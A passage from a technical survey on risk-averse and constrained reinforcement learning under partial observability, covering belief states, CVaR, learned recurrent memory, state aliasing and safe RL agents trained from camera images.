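These weights replace the joint distribution and are no larger than an ordinary belief. In the variant with unseen payments, a reward of 4 is a cost of −4. With $\kappa=0.5$, the state in which the first door paid gets a factor of $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, and the other state gets a factor of 1. If the agent opened the left door first, the weights are 0.12 for a good left door and 0.88 for a good right door. The agent still believes that the doors are equally likely to be good, but it plans as though the right one were more likely to be, so it finds the hedge.

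*Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation* (2024) uses a similar "risk belief", but doesn't rescale the weights to sum to one, because they also include the risk-sensitive reward. Laschos and colleagues extend the idea to utilities that are sums of exponentials, with one set of weights for each term. With three terms and 100 hidden states, this takes 300 weights. Storing the joint distribution of hidden state and accumulated cost, with the cost divided into 1,000 levels, would take 100,000. This advantage disappears if a utility needs many terms.

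### Whether hidden facts should count like chance

The four measures also reflect a disagreement about what risk aversion is for. A door's contents are already settled when the agent arrives, but the good door's 10% chance of failing is not yet resolved. One view is that a risk-averse agent should treat both kinds of uncertainty alike. A pedestrian hit by a car is hurt just as badly whether the car's estimate of the pedestrian's position was wrong or its brakes failed at random. An agent that cares only about outcomes has no reason to distinguish between choices that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The *PEGASUS* rewriting supports this view because it turns chance into hidden fact without changing anything the agent could experience.

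*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* argues for applying the risk measure only to uncertainty about the present state, warning that a planner may choose actions that are "safe in expectation but catastrophic for a fraction of the belief". This is a good reason not to average over hidden states. But an action can also be safe on average and catastrophic for a fraction of the random outcomes, so the warning doesn't explain why the planner should average over outcomes.

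A stronger reason for special caution is that hidden facts can persist, but the CVaR of the total realised return already reflects this, with no separate rule for hidden states. Suppose an agent must commit itself to opening the left door 100 times. In the twin, the payments are independent, so the average payment has a mean of 2.3, a standard deviation of only 0.7, and a CVaR of about 1.4 at $\alpha=0.25$. If the good door stays in one place throughout, the average is either about 8.6 or exactly −4, and its CVaR is −4, which reflects the greater danger of persistent ignorance in this case.

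An agent can often reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state by looking again, and the value it calculates for looking already includes how much a better-informed choice would improve its return. An extra penalty on this uncertainty is not needed to reward looking, and it would apply just as heavily at a junction with no sign to read.

The opposite position is that an agent should average over hidden states and save its caution for other risks. This suits an operator with thousands of robots, because if each robot faces its own independent hidden state, good and bad cases largely cancel out across the fleet. But independent outcome noise cancels out in the same way, so this is a reason to be nearly risk-neutral about both.

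The best reason to treat uncertainty about the hidden state differently from chance in the environment is that the agent may have less reliable probabilities for one than for the other. A robot may have measured over thousands of trials how often a good door gives a reward, while its belief about which door is good rests on an untested model of its sensors. Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961, and a designer could reasonably build in extra caution for the same reason. Because that caution would be a response to doubtful probabilities, it would apply equally to a badly measured chance of reward, and it would not apply to an exact belief about the hidden state.

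## What recurrent and other learned memories recover

Most learning agents lack the probabilities needed to compute an exact belief state, so they rely on a memory, which is a summary of the history that a network learns to compute. A memory can in principle serve a risk-averse agent as well as a belief state does, but it often retains less information because training shapes it only through the experience the agent collects and the loss it minimises.

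### How a learned memory replaces a belief

Storing a separate decision for every history is not feasible. According to *Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs* (2024), the storage this requires grows exponentially with time. With five possible observations and three possible actions, the tenth decision alone would need a table with over 500 billion entries.

A recurrent network instead keeps a vector $m_t$ of fixed size and updates it at every step:

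$$m_t=u(m_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t).$$

The belief update also combines the old summary, the last action and the new observation, but it follows Bayes' rule, whereas $u$ starts with random weights and must be trained. A fixed window keeps its contents unchanged, so the agent only has to learn how to use them. A transformer also receives a window, usually a longer one, and learns which entries matter for the current decision.

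Most agents train their memory with the same loss as their policy, and this loss does not require the memory to predict the hidden state. The training algorithm, backpropagation through time, works backwards through the successive updates of $m_t$ to calculate how each weight affected the loss. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, point out that a memory trained this way encodes what the policy needs for acting.

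The return distribution given a memory is a mixture over the histories that produce it:

$$p(G\mid m)=\sum_h \Pr(h\mid m)\,p(G\mid h).$$

If every history that produces $m$ contains the cue "left", the mixture no longer includes the returns that follow "right", and the distribution narrows. In the two-door task, one reliable bit removes all 39.69 of the aliasing spread. A memory is computed from the full history, so it cannot remove more spread than that history does.

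A risk-averse agent can lose much more from a memory that is sometimes wrong than from one that is sometimes blank. A memory that stores the wrong cue in 10% of episodes is equivalent to a cue that is right 90% of the time, so it removes 64% of the aliasing spread. The matching door then has a CVaR of −0.64 at $\alpha=0.25$, and the agent still takes the exit, which returns 2. If the memory is instead blank in 10% of episodes and correct in the rest, the agent can exit when it is blank and otherwise open a door with a CVaR of 4.4, for an average return of 7.94.

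An agent that can tell when it has forgotten may also look again. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulates this in a T-maze, where the agent can look at an object that shows which end holds the reward. With perfect memory, the agent looked once and went to the correct end. With a 40% chance of losing its memory, it learned to look at the object more times, and with a 70% chance it went back to check after forgetting. With no memory at all, it guessed without looking.

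How much a memory has to store depends on what the agent will do. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, calculate the minimum memory needed to reproduce a given expert's behaviour. In one of their tasks, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then waits. While it waits, neither fact affects its actions, but it has to remember both, which takes two bits. It needs one bit after the grasp and none after the placement.

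An expert that opens the door matching the cue has to remember one bit from the cue until the junction, while an expert that always takes the exit doesn't have to remember anything. A memory can therefore hold everything a cautious policy needs and still lack the cue, which a bolder policy would need to be safe.

### Cues that arrive too early

A memory window fails abruptly once the cue falls outside it. If the cue appeared ten steps before the junction, a window of ten observations, including the present one, no longer contains it, so the agent judges the doors exactly as a memoryless agent does. A window of eleven observations would raise the matching door's CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ from −4 to 4.4.

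Short windows are adequate for hidden facts that earlier observations keep revealing, but a cue shown only once is a harder test. Jeen and colleagues tested agents on simulated robots whose observations vanished at random 20% of the time, so all four observations in a window would be missing only 0.16% of the time. Tao and colleagues note that in half of a popular set of robot tasks, the agent needs only a few past steps to work out its velocity.

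*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports a related threshold for a transformer that repeatedly chose among three options with unknown rewards. Shrinking its context window sharply reduced the reward it earned, and below a certain window size it stopped exploring.

A recurrent network has no fixed limit on how long it can remember, but training usually limits how far back it can learn what to store. Backpropagating through a whole episode takes a lot of computation, so algorithms cut episodes into segments and stop the gradient at the start of each one. Suppose the cue comes 20 steps before the door and segments last 16 steps. The gradient from the reward can then adjust how the network used its memory during the last 16 steps, but not how it handled the cue in an earlier segment. The network may still carry a trace of the cue by accident and learn to read it, but no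 gradient from the reward teaches it to store the cue.

Louette and colleagues trained a small drone to catch another one that could disappear behind a wall. They used 16-step segments at 25 steps per second, so each segment covered 0.64 seconds of an episode lasting up to ten seconds. They did not vary the segment length. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) did vary it, and treats it as one of four main design choices, along with the learning algorithm, the type of recurrent network and its inputs. According to Jeen and colleagues, that paper's main finding is that a well-implemented standard recurrent agent outperforms methods designed for particular kinds of partial observability.

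Long delays remain difficult even when an expert demonstrates the right choice. Li and colleagues trained recurrent networks to imitate experts on two standard memory tests. Only 87 of 192 runs met their criteria for having learned the required memory, and none of the 32 runs that had to keep two or three bits for 100 steps did. In a separate task with camera images, also training the network to predict the expert's future behaviour raised the success rate at the longest delay from 8% to 57%. A reinforcement learning agent must also discover that the remembered information is valuable, which these networks never had to do.

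### A policy with memory and a critic without it

Giving the policy a memory is not enough if the critic receives only the current observation. Suppose the policy learns by increasing the CVaR that the critic predicts. Early in training, the policy ignores the cue when it opens doors, so the critic learns that each door loses 55% of the time and assigns both doors a CVaR of −4 after either cue. The policy learns to exit, and remembering the cue would not improve the critic's estimate of any action.

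The critic is no more helpful if the policy already opens the matching door. As with the confounded log, its training data then include each door mainly from episodes where that door is good, so it predicts a CVaR of about 4.4 for either door, whatever the cue. If the policy starts to open the wrong door, the critic won't correct it until enough losses accumulate to spoil its estimates for both doors.

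Some risk-neutral algorithms avoid this bias by training the policy on whole returns and using the critic only as a baseline, a number subtracted from each return to reduce noise. Because the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, so an aliased critic slows learning but does not bias it.

The drone experiment's evidence on critics without memory is hard to interpret. Louette and colleagues trained the same recurrent policy with four critics, all of which received the true state during training. The critic that also received the current observation and previous action, but no memory, never led to a useful policy in 20 runs in either arena. They attribute this failure to how little the observation and action reveal compared with the history. That cannot be the full explanation, because a critic with the state alone had even less information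 and trained a successful policy. The extra inputs may have made the critic harder to train.

Reusing the policy's memory as the critic's only input can cause a problem. If the policy doesn't need to distinguish two histories, its memory may be the same for both, even when they lead to different hidden states. For example, a cautious policy that exits after either cue can discard the cue, but a critic that shares its memory then can't predict the return from opening a door.

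### Different histories, same internal state

A network can create aliasing even when its inputs identify the state perfectly. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (El Asri and Trischler, 2019) demonstrates this in a maze from McCallum's doctoral thesis. The agent starts at a junction. Turning right gives a reward of −0.5 and leads to dead end A, while turning left gives −0.7 and leads to dead end B. At either dead end, the agent should turn right, which gives 0.7 at A and 1 at B. The best plan is therefore left and then right, for a total of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for turning right twice.

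Although the agent's input showed exactly where it was, El Asri and Trischler suspected that a recurrent network trained by policy gradient would merge the two dead ends, because the same action is best in both. Policy gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly and do not require the network to represent how much each action is worth. They tested two common recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, in 50 runs each. The table gives the number of runs that failed to find the best plan.

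| Training method | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 14 | 10 |
| With a bonus for varied actions | 6 | 1 |
| With a baseline from a separate network | 17 | 0 |
| With a baseline from the same network | 11 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, best action at A reversed | 0 | 4 |
| Q-learning | 5 | 2 |

In a failed run, the distance between the network's internal states for the two dead ends quickly fell to zero. Failures became rarer when the dead ends required different actions. Q-learning also failed less often. It has to predict different rewards at A and B, so it can't merge them without making errors. El Asri and Trischler attribute its remaining failures to too little exploration. In a harder version, where each move consisted of two symbols, policy gradient failed in 46 of 50 runs when both dead ends required the same move and in 5 when they required different ones.

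The results show that recurrent networks merge states, but not exactly how merging causes the failures. If an agent learned from its estimate of the next state's value, merging would give both dead ends the same value, and the right turn would always look better because it has the smaller penalty. But policy gradient uses the actual returns, which are still higher for going left once the agent reliably turns right at the dead ends. If it turns right with the same probability at both, going to A gives a higher average return until that probability reaches 83%. Early in training, the agent may therefore settle on A before it is skilled enough to benefit from B. But simpler networks without recurrence never failed on the same maze, so B's early disadvantage can't be the only cause.

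For risk-averse agents, the study suggests training the memory to predict returns as well as actions. A distributional critic would discourage merging histories even more than Q-learning does, because it also has to separate histories with equal mean returns but different tails, such as those leading to the steady and wild doors.

### The learning trap

A risk-averse agent may never collect the data that would train its memory. At $\alpha=0.25$, the argument for the two-door task runs as follows:

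1. At the start of training, the agent's memory keeps nothing useful, so either door loses 55% of the time.
2. Opening a door has a CVaR of −4 and the exit pays 2, so the agent learns to exit.
3. Once it always exits, every episode returns 2 after either cue. Remembering the cue would make no difference to its returns, so no update trains the memory to keep it.
4. Without the cue, opening a door remains as risky as it was at the start, and the agent continues to exit.

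The agent still prefers the exit after partial progress, because the belief thresholds found earlier apply here too. It has to pick the correct door more than 95% of the time before opening doors beats the exit. A risk-neutral agent exceeds its threshold of 48% by guessing, so it opens doors from the beginning and can learn from the payments why the cue matters.

Risk-neutral agents also learn to avoid exploring if the safe option is good enough. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes this problem for agents that must learn about a new environment over several episodes. Exploring lowers reward at first and raises it later only if the agent reliably uses what it finds. An untrained agent does not, so training teaches it to avoid exploring, and it never learns to use the results.

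Norman and Clune's simplest test offered several options with unknown payments and one whose known payment was above average but not the best. A recurrent agent trained on total reward scored 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling, a standard exploration rule that involves no such training. Norman and Clune instead trained one policy to explore and another to use what it found, and combined them only afterwards, which scored 127.7. In two maze tasks, existing methods with memory scored close to zero, and longer training did not help. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) had already described learning to explore and exploit together as a chicken-and-egg problem, and also proposed separate training objectives.

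In the two-door task, a risk-neutral agent would be trapped if the exit's return were between 2.3 (the mean return of a guess) and 8.6 (the mean return of the matching door). For a risk-averse agent with $\alpha=0.25$, the range is −4 to 4.4, so even a poor exit can trap it.

Some risk-averse algorithms have a further problem. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a common method that plays $N$ episodes, finds the threshold $q$ below which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns lie, and updates the policy $\pi$ in the direction

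$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,G_i\le q}(G_i-q)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

Episodes with returns above $q$ have no effect, which Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". If all the worst returns are equal, $G_i=q$ for each of them and the update is zero.

Both problems occur at the junction. An agent that chooses among the two doors and the exit at random loses in 37% of episodes, so the worst quarter of its returns are all −4. By Greenberg and colleagues' theorem, a batch of 400 episodes then has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of updating the agent at all. If the agent instead starts out exiting so often that it loses in under a quarter of episodes, the threshold is $q=2$. Wins are above it and exits contribute zero, so only losses count, and each one makes the agent less likely to open the door it chose.

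Greenberg and colleagues observed this blindness in a maze where a short path sometimes led past a guard who demanded a large payment. A longer path avoided the guard and had the best CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of those episodes ranked among the worst 5%, so it never learned to prefer that path. The agent couldn't observe whether a guard was present, but memory would not have helped, because the guard's presence was drawn again at random in every episode.

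The full trap, in which a risk-averse agent fails to train a memory that would have made the risk acceptable, has been argued for but not demonstrated. Norman and Clune's agents had memory but were risk-neutral, and Greenberg and colleagues' agents were risk-averse but had no memory. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) comes close to combining memory with risk aversion, because its method optimises CVaR across tasks when the agent isn't told which task it faces. The method samples the hardest tasks more often in training to improve performance on them, not to test whether caution stops an agent from learning what to remember.

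Some agents may still escape. If an agent occasionally acts at random and stores the results, a critic with its own memory can learn from those rare door openings, even while the policy always exits. With random openings in 2% of episodes, about one episode in 100 would show the matching door being opened. The critic could learn slowly from these episodes if its memory can retain the cue.

Another remedy is to introduce caution gradually. Greenberg and colleagues start training at $\alpha=1$ and lower $\alpha$ over the first 80% of training. In the two-door task, this should let the agent learn to use the cue while it is still willing to guess, and it would still prefer the matching door at $\alpha=0.25$. This would not help if the exit gave a reward of 3, because even a risk-neutral agent that had not yet learned the cue would then leave. In the maze, gradual caution alone led the agent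 to the short path. The agent found the long path only when training also included dangerous conditions more often.

### What memory recovers on benchmarks

Tao and colleagues' benchmark, POBAX, consists of tasks they call memory-improvable, meaning that agents with more state information outperform agents with less when other factors are roughly equal. The tasks include mazes, simulated robots seen through a camera, and a version of the survival game Crafter with the player's inventory hidden.

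In Battleship, the least informed agent observes only whether its last shot hit. An agent with "perfect memory" receives a grid of all its previous hits and misses, and a fully informed agent also sees the ships. The gap between the first two agents is the most that memory could recover. Memory cannot reveal the ships that the third agent sees, so the gap between the second and third agents resembles the spread that remains once the history is known.

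Tao and colleagues tested a recurrent network, the same network with the λ-discrepancy as an extra loss, and a transformer, with 30 runs per method. All three outperformed agents that used only the current observation but fell short of the better-informed agents. Some of the shortfall may have little to do with memory. In two of the mazes, agents learned effectively only with 256 or 512 copies of the environment running in parallel, and Tao and colleagues left out a third maze because it also posed a severe exploration problem.

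These results show that learned memory recovers part of the available benefit across quite varied tasks. They can't show how often memory helps in general, because the tasks were selected as ones where it does. They are also mean returns, so they don't show whether memory narrowed the agents' return distributions or improved the lower tail.

Some agents combine memory with a risk-sensitive distributional critic. The wheeled robot of Choi and colleagues is one, but every version had memory, so its results don't isolate what memory contributed.

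### Remembering how sure to be

An accurate summary of the evidence can still omit how reliable that evidence was. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) tests whether a recurrent agent benefits from storing the summary and the reliability separately. The agent uses RWKV, a type of recurrent network that can be trained in parallel like a transformer. It keeps a running estimate $\mu_t$ and an uncertainty statistic $\Sigma_t$, and its policy and critic each receive both.

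In the test, a hidden label is either −1 or +1, and each reading equals the label plus noise. The noise's standard deviation is also hidden and changes between episodes, ranging from 0.3 to 1.2. The agent can wait for another reading, for a reward of −0.05, or guess the label, for a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

Suppose two readings average 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the label is almost certainly +1. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the probability of +1 is only 80%, and guessing +1 has a mean reward of 0.6 but a CVaR of −0.6 at $\alpha=0.25$. An agent that stores only the average can't distinguish the two cases, which matters more the more risk-averse it is.

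Xiao's agents were risk-neutral, and the differences between them were small. The table shows their average rewards over three runs, including a test with more noise than in training.

| Agent | All episodes | Very noisy episodes | More noise than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 | 0.809 | 0.630 |
| Recurrent summary | 0.924 | 0.820 | 0.643 |
| Summary and uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.822 | 0.650 |

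The gaps between the two recurrent agents are smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment doesn't establish that the uncertainty statistic helps. Memory also has little to recover in this task, because a memoryless agent can wait for a single reading far enough from zero to be convincing. Training the network to match the exact belief lowered its score under increased noise to 0.634.

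Even recurrent agents can have difficulty learning when to stop gathering evidence. In *Better Safe than Sorry* (2018), a recurrent agent failed to learn to wait until it was confident. Agents with a separate module for accumulating evidence did much better, and came close to the best possible score when they only had to learn the module's decision threshold.

Agents built on language models can lose track of uncertainty when they write notes for later use. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a web service unresponsive and records that it has failed, when it may only have been limiting requests. The agent then avoids the service and never collects the evidence that would correct the note, like the cautious agent that never opens a door. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions with a confidence score for each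 and updates the scores as evidence arrives. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, it succeeded in 59.9% of episodes. Keeping only the most likely conclusion reduced this to 28.7%, while keeping the alternatives but hiding their scores reduced it only to 51.8%, so most of the benefit came from remembering the alternatives. The scores come from a language model's judgement and are not calibrated probabilities, so an agent could not safely use them to calculate a CVaR.

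## Results from safe reinforcement learning agents with memory

Many researchers who build agents for hazardous tasks measure harm separately from reward. For example, a robot might earn reward for reaching a goal and incur a cost whenever it enters a danger zone. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose cost stays under a limit. Most safe agents with memory come from this field, so it is the obvious place to look for evidence that memory removes needless caution.

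### A limit on expected cost

Write $J_R(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward, $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost and $d$ for the limit. The problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

The usual method, which *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes for the algorithm PPO-Lagrangian, trains one critic for reward and another for cost. A multiplier $\nu\ge 0$ acts as a price on cost. The policy maximises $J_R-\nu J_C$, while the price rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below:

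$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu+\varepsilon\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

with a small step size $\varepsilon$.

In the two-door task, suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever a door gives a reward of −4, and its average cost per episode must not exceed 0.2. A memoryless agent incurs the cost 55% of the time it opens a door, so it can open one in only 36% of episodes, and its average return is 2.11. An agent that remembers a reliable cue incurs the cost only 10% of the time it opens the matching door, so it can open that door in every episode and average 8.6 under the same limit.

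The memoryless agent holds back here and gives up reward because it can't tell the doors apart, not because its outcomes vary. Its limit applies to expected cost, and the average of 0.1 for the good door and 1 for the bad one is 0.55. The agent would behave the same way in the twin task, or if each door had a fixed cost of 0.55. So an agent with a limit on expected cost can lose reward because of aliasing, but it can't mistake aliasing for risk in the way an agent that maximises CVaR does.

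Unlike a limit on expected cost, a limit on the tail of the cost is sensitive to spread. For costs, CVaR is the average over the highest fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. In the earlier example of a rare hazard, going ahead costs 100 on 2% of visits and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost is 2, the same as for a route with a fixed toll of 2, so a limit of 3 on expected cost allows both. At $\alpha=0.25$, the hazard's CVaR is 8 and the toll's is still 2, so a limit of 3 on CVaR allows only the toll route.

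*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) enforces a limit on tail cost by training an implicit quantile network on the whole distribution of future costs. The network trains on its own estimate at the next step, so errors from aliasing can spread to earlier states, as they did for returns. After the cue "left", a policy that always opens left has a cost CVaR of 0.4 at $\alpha=0.25$, but one-step learning at an aliased junction would predict 1.

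### How aliasing enters the cost estimate

Averaging over hidden states causes no error in expected cost if the averages use the right weights, but in practice the weights are often wrong. Many algorithms train their critics on a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes episodes from older policies. The hidden states behind an observation may have occurred in different proportions in those episodes than they do under the current policy.

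Suppose the agent can also leave at the cue, and its buffer contains as many visits to the junction after "left" as after "right". A one-step critic that receives only the current observation predicts a cost of 0.55 for the left door. Two policies both open the left door at the junction, but one enters only after "left" and the other only after "right".

| Policy | Predicted cost per episode | True cost per episode |
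|---|---|---|
| Enter after "left", open left | 0.275 | 0.05 |
| Enter after "right", open left | 0.275 | 0.5 |

If the limit were 0.3, the critic would approve the second policy, which exceeds it. If the limit were 0.2, the critic would reject the first policy, which is safe. Aliasing can therefore make a constrained agent take too much risk or be too cautious, even though the limit applies only to an average.

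Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, analyse the same problem for agents with a short memory. Their agent treats its last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations as the state and learns in the resulting simplified model. If a corridor is so long that the cue is no longer in the agent's memory, this model gives each door a probability of one half and makes both errors in the table. They point out that truncating history changes which policies appear to satisfy the limit, as well as how good they look.

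Their bound on the error, for costs between 0 and 1 per step, is

$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The parameter $\kappa$ describes how fast old information loses its importance. When two agents with different histories take the same new action and receive the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink to at most $1-\kappa$ times its previous value. If the agent lowers its limit from $d$ to $d-\delta(l)$, every policy that satisfies the lower limit in the simplified model satisfies the original limit in the real environment.

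With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa=0.5$, an agent with a limit of 1 would have to aim for 0.80 if $l=10$ and 0.22 if $l=8$. At $l=7$, the margin exceeds the limit. If old information fades more slowly, with $\kappa=0.1$, the agent needs $l=66$ for roughly the same margin as $l=10$ with $\kappa=0.5$. An agent with a shorter memory must therefore be more cautious to keep the same guarantee. These are worst-case margins, and a particular agent may need a much smaller one.

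The guarantee does not cover the two-door task because no positive $\kappa$ satisfies the condition. An agent given a reliable "left" cue and one given a reliable "right" cue hold opposite beliefs, and walking down a corridor brings those beliefs no closer. In partially observable gridworlds, Zaccaria and colleagues observed that their algorithm converged for different history lengths.

### Safe agents that learn from a camera

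*Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) presents Safe SLAC, an early agent with memory and a cost limit. It learned six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gym. In five, the robot travels past hazards to a goal, and in the sixth it pushes a box to the goal. The robot sees only small images from its own camera, so it has to remember hazards that have left its view.

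Safe SLAC learns a model that predicts the next image, reward and cost. The model keeps a running estimate, called the latent state, of the hidden state. The critics and the policy take this estimate as input. The cost limit was 25 per episode.

Hogewind and colleagues first tried to adjust the multiplier using the cost critic's predictions, but the critic's errors were large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies. They attribute the errors to strong partial observability, training on old experience and one-step learning, all three of which are present in the replay buffer example. They then adjusted the multiplier using the costs the agent actually incurred. In the example, this would increase the penalty on the policy that enters after "right", but the critic still couldn't distinguish that policy from the safe one. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that multiplier methods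 may satisfy a limit only on average if the cost critic is inaccurate.

With this change, the agent stayed within the cost limit in every task except one with a four-legged robot, where it went slightly over. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate lowered the cost but also reduced the reward somewhat. The main competitor, LAMBDA, also learned from images. It samples several plausible models of the environment and trains its cost critic on the worst predicted cost. Hogewind and colleagues argue that this pessimism leaves part of the allowed cost unused. On one task, Safe SLAC needed about 40% more experience to match LAMBDA's reward but then kept improving. LAMBDA's pessimism comes from uncertainty about the model, so it might occur even in an agent that could see everything.

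On a navigation task called PointGoal2, Hogewind and colleagues compared two policies under the same safety limit. One received the latent state, inferred from the full history, and the other received a truncated history. Both ended up safe, but the policy with the latent state earned more reward. This would be expected if the truncated history left the agent unsure about hazards, so it kept its distance. But the latent state may also have helped because it is a compact input that the model had already learned to compute, whereas the other policy had to interpret a sequence of observations itself. The comparison covers one task with three random seeds, and both agents had some memory.

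In the box-pushing task, Safe SLAC was safe but earned hardly any reward. Hogewind and colleagues attribute the low reward to the box blocking the robot's view while it pushes. Simpler algorithms that received sensor readings instead of images earned much more.

In *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a limit on expected cost is too soft, because it allows dangerous states if they are rare enough. They train a barrier function, a score that should be positive in safe latent states and negative in unsafe ones. Each score must also exceed a fraction of the previous one, so that a positive score stays positive. The agent receives a penalty whenever its policy or its barrier function breaks these conditions.

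On each of the same six tasks, this agent had a lower final cost than Safe SLAC and LAMBDA. It also incurred less cost during training on all but one, and its reward was similar or higher. It struggled to earn reward in the box-pushing task too.

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that partial observability weakens their method, which they say offers no formal guarantee. The condition on the next score uses the expected latent state. If the agent could be about to enter either a safe state or an unsafe one, the expected latent state lies between them, and its score may well be positive. The experiments also provide little evidence about memory. The model's transitions use a recurrent network, but Zhan and colleagues write the policy as a function of the encoded current image, and they did not compare agents with more and less history.

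### Excessive caution without aliasing

A third agent shows that a safety mechanism can cause excessive caution by itself. In *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Doan, Le and Ta (2025) describe their problem as a POMDP, but in their experiments the agent saw the whole grid, which it had to cross to reach a goal without stepping into lava.

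The research began with an existing method that uses earlier tasks to score actions and treats any action with a below-average score as unsafe. Almost every state has such an action, including states with no lava nearby. An agent with this rule stayed near its starting point and earned no reward. It had a full view of both safe and dangerous squares, though an observer might have concluded that it couldn't tell them apart.

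Doan and colleagues added a check on the state. An encoder turns each image into a vector, and is trained to place vectors for states of the same kind close together and those for safe and unsafe states far apart. The agent stores up to 100 vectors from states where it got into trouble. It applies the old rule only if the current vector is close, on average, to a random sample of ten stored ones. With this check the agent reached the goal and had the highest reward of the five agents on two of the three maps. It stepped into lava more often than the overcautious agent but less often than agents without a safety mechanism.

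The stored vectors are a kind of memory, but they contain no record of the current episode. They would make the problem worse at an aliased junction, because the junction has the same vector whichever door is good. After a few losses, the agent would treat every later visit as unsafe.

### Short windows and predicted hazards

Some recent agents predict danger directly from a short history. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, compress the last $W$ steps into a summary $x$ and train a network to predict the risk $\hat\rho(x,a)$ that action $a$ will soon cause a violation. They also train several critics. If $Q^+$ is the highest of the critics' estimates and $Q^-$ the lowest, the agent values an action at

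$$Q(x,a)=(1-\hat\rho)\,Q^+(x,a)+\hat\rho\,Q^-(x,a).$$

It considers only actions whose predicted risk is below a threshold, and if there are none, it takes the least risky action.

At the two-door junction without the cue, each door has a predicted risk of 0.55. With enough data, the critics' estimates converge, as those of an ensemble do at an aliased observation, so $Q^+$ and $Q^-$ are both 2.3 and the formula has no effect. Only the threshold and a penalty on predicted risk, which the method adds during training, can make the agent cautious. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent opens the matching door, which has a risk of 0.1, if the cue is in its window, and takes the exit if it is not.

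Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the agent on simulated insulin treatment for ten virtual patients in each of two age groups. The agent received glucose readings but no information about meals, and insulin acts with a delay. It kept glucose in the target range 82.0% of the time for adults and 71.6% for adolescents, the best results of the methods tested. A planner that maintained a belief state did worse in both groups and took about nine times as long to run. For adolescents, the planner reduced dangerously low glucose but left glucose too high much more often, which looks like excessive caution about insulin. Because the planner had a belief state, lack of memory is an unlikely explanation, and an inaccurate model of the patient is more plausible.

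In the theoretical analysis, the error from using a window shrinks only with a longer window, not with more data. This error has a factor of $1/(1-\beta)^2$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor, while errors in the predicted risk have a factor of only $1/(1-\beta)$. At $\beta=0.9$, these factors are 100 and 10.

Other recent work uses world models, learned simulators where an agent can practise. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses one to train robot controllers that follow instructions. It counts a run as a success only if the robot finishes the task without a collision. An agent that stays safe by doing nothing therefore gets no credit, though it could score well on a measure of safety violations alone. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern when they ask whether an apparent improvement comes from a better risk model or from frequent safe stops.

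### Training with the true state

Researchers can read the hidden state from a simulator and use it during training, even if the finished agent won't have access to it. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with two world models. One learns from camera images, the other from privileged information such as the positions of hazards and the robot's velocity. The critics receive both models' states. Training also pushes the camera model's state towards one that includes the privileged information. After training, the agent uses only the camera model and the policy.

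The closest comparison is SafeDreamer, which has a recurrent world model but no privileged information. Huang and colleagues also adapted three other methods that use privileged information. The table gives averages over three tasks with simulated walking robots.

| Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Imitates a privileged teacher | 1.08 | 11.87 |
| Predicts the privileged information | 3.27 | 4.43 |
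| Scaffolder | 3.38 | 4.67 |
| PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 |

Most of the improvement came from a four-legged robot that had to avoid fixed hazards. Its reward rose from 2.54 to 14.18, while its cost fell slightly, from 1.00 to 0.92. Recognising which routes are safe would produce this result, but so could walking better.

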